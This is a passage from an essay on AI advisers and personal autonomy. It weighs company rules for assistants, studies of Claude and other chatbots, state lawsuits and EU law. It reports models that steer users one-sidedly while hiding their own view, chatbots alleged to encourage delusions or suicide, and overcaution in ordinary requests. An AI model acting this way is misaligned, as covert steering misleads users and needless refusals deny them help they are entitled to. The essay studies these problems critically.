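*Who Goes First?* (2022), a later experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, found another drawback to friction. Among 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with AI help, those who had to record their own opinion before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Friction therefore seems to make people less likely to accept advice, good or bad. That is a reason to use it when a tool might displace someone's values, and to leave it out when the tool is reporting a dangerous drug interaction.

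### What companies tell their assistants to do

General-purpose chatbots now give advice on matters such as resignation letters and divorce, and their makers publish rules for it. Anthropic uses one such document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), to train its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* states that Claude should respect people's right to make choices within their own lives, even choices that may harm them. If someone wants to do something legal but very dangerous, or begin a risky personal venture, Claude may express concern but should accept that "this is the person's decision to make." The restaurant is a risky personal venture, so Claude should inform the woman, warn her if necessary, and then help.

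The document also tells Claude to consider users' long-term wellbeing "without being paternalistic". It treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn programming. This test is a modest version of the ideal adviser idea and has the same weakness, because Claude has to guess what the person would think on reflection.

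Askell and Carlsmith add a reason for restraint that does not apply to a human adviser. Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards its own views could make society think more alike. They therefore rule out manipulation and misleading emphasis, and ask Claude to encourage independent thinking. They also set absolute limits, which no user can lift, on a few kinds of help that could cause catastrophic harm to others, such as help with biological weapons.

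The 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, instructed them to point out briefly when a request seemed to conflict with the user's long-term goals, and then to respect the user's decision. In one example, a user who has previously said he is saving for a house asks for a resignation letter because he is sick of his job and is quitting tomorrow (OpenAI, 2025). In the approved reply, the model reminds him of the house and suggests alternatives before drafting anything.

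The reminder is useful, but the example puts the man's earlier goal ahead of his present request, which raises the question of which one the tool should follow. He may have decided that the house can wait. A better reply would give him both the warning and the letter, since he could still decide not to send it.

Other examples in that edition are closer to soft paternalism. A user who has not slept for two nights and feels close to "universal truths" asks for flights to Iceland the next day, and the approved reply encourages him to rest and talk to someone he trusts instead of listing flights. When a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, the model should help her think it through and leave the decision to her. When someone who has lost his job and cannot pay the rent asks where to buy rope, the model should treat the question as a possible sign that he is considering suicide.

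The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec appeared on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company reorganised it around five values, including human agency and harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means making people better able to understand, choose and act for themselves, and the new edition adds default rules for doing so.

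The two values can conflict when a user wants to take a large risk. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also explains why the company does not want its models to act on their own idea of what is good. OpenAI says that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. It adds that intelligence alone cannot settle trade-offs between values. For example, a model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without first demanding an ethical justification from the user. This resembles Estlund's view that knowing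 better does not give anyone authority over others.

### What the assistants actually do

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, using software that kept the conversations private. They looked for three risks to users: forming false beliefs, making value judgements that were not really their own, and acting against their own values.

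Severe risks were rare. The most common, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so even a rate of one in a thousand would affect many people.

A tool can weaken someone's autonomy without refusing her anything, as the worst conversations show. Some users asked the chatbot what to say to a partner, received complete messages with instructions on when to send them, and came back for more, sometimes over a hundred times. A few later regretted it, and one wrote "it wasn't me". Others asked the chatbot's permission for everyday decisions.

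In most cases Sharma and colleagues could measure only the potential for harm, because they could not see what users did afterwards. They also point out that deferring is not always a loss. For example, a man who lets Claude choose his train gives up nothing he cares about.

In the study, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Companies that train models to earn approval may therefore be training them to take over decisions. Many people may also simply like to defer, even after thinking it over. The risky conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers do not know why.

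A tool can also fail by pushing the user without telling her. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) gave six models 220 questions that have no correct answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They made each model pick a side, then started new conversations in which they posed as a user who leaned towards one side and wanted help thinking the question through.

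When the user leaned against the side the model had picked, 46 percent of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with only 16 percent when the user leaned the same way as the model. Of all the critical replies, 85 percent never mentioned that the model had a view. All six models argued for either side at nearly full strength when asked, so they were able to set their own views aside.

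Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed a view in 42 percent of its critical replies, GPT-5.6 Terra in 9 percent and Grok 4.6 in 1 percent. On public policy, three models mostly went along with the user, Grok tended to argue for its own side, and two usually gave no verdict.

A model's "view" here is only the side it picks when forced to choose. Pradhan and colleagues used other AI models to score the replies and did not test whether the replies changed anyone's mind. Still, the pattern conflicts with Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, which both reject selective emphasis. It matters most in disagreements about values, where a tool has the least justification for steering people. If the woman asks for help deciding and receives a one-sided list of a restaurant's drawbacks, she may mistake it for a neutral summary. A reply that openly favoured keeping the savings, and then gave the best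 case for the restaurant, would leave her freer to disagree.

Courts may soon consider the opposite complaint, that chatbots do too little to stop people. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, which Florida had already sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and either assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different ages. The courts have not yet ruled on the allegations.

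If the states win, companies will have a strong reason to make their assistants more cautious. That would be welcome in conversations about suicide. But a company that fears lawsuits may also make its assistant more cautious in conversations about restaurants and resignation letters, where unnecessary caution hurts the user.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has rules on both manipulation and human oversight. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty in similar ways.

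The requirement of significant harm leaves a large gap. A landlord's chatbot that tricked the woman into losing her savings might well break the law. A bank's chatbot that tricked her into *keeping* them would interfere with her cognitive autonomy just as much, but it probably would not break the law, because she would be no poorer. Most of the steering that Pradhan and colleagues found would also be too mild to meet the requirement.

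The EU AI Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, resist relying on them too much, ignore or reverse their output, and stop them. The Act set most of these rules to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

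These rules protect the person who operates the system, who may not be the person whose choice is at stake. If a bank in Dublin used AI to block a customer's transfer, a clerk might be able to reverse the block, but the customer would not. A system that only judged whether the customer was spending her own money wisely might not count as high-risk.

The EU's older data protection law, the GDPR, might help her more. It restricts decisions that computers make about people without meaningful human involvement, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such decisions, people can generally give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. A bank bound by these rules could still block the transfer, but the customer could make it explain its decision and listen to her answer.
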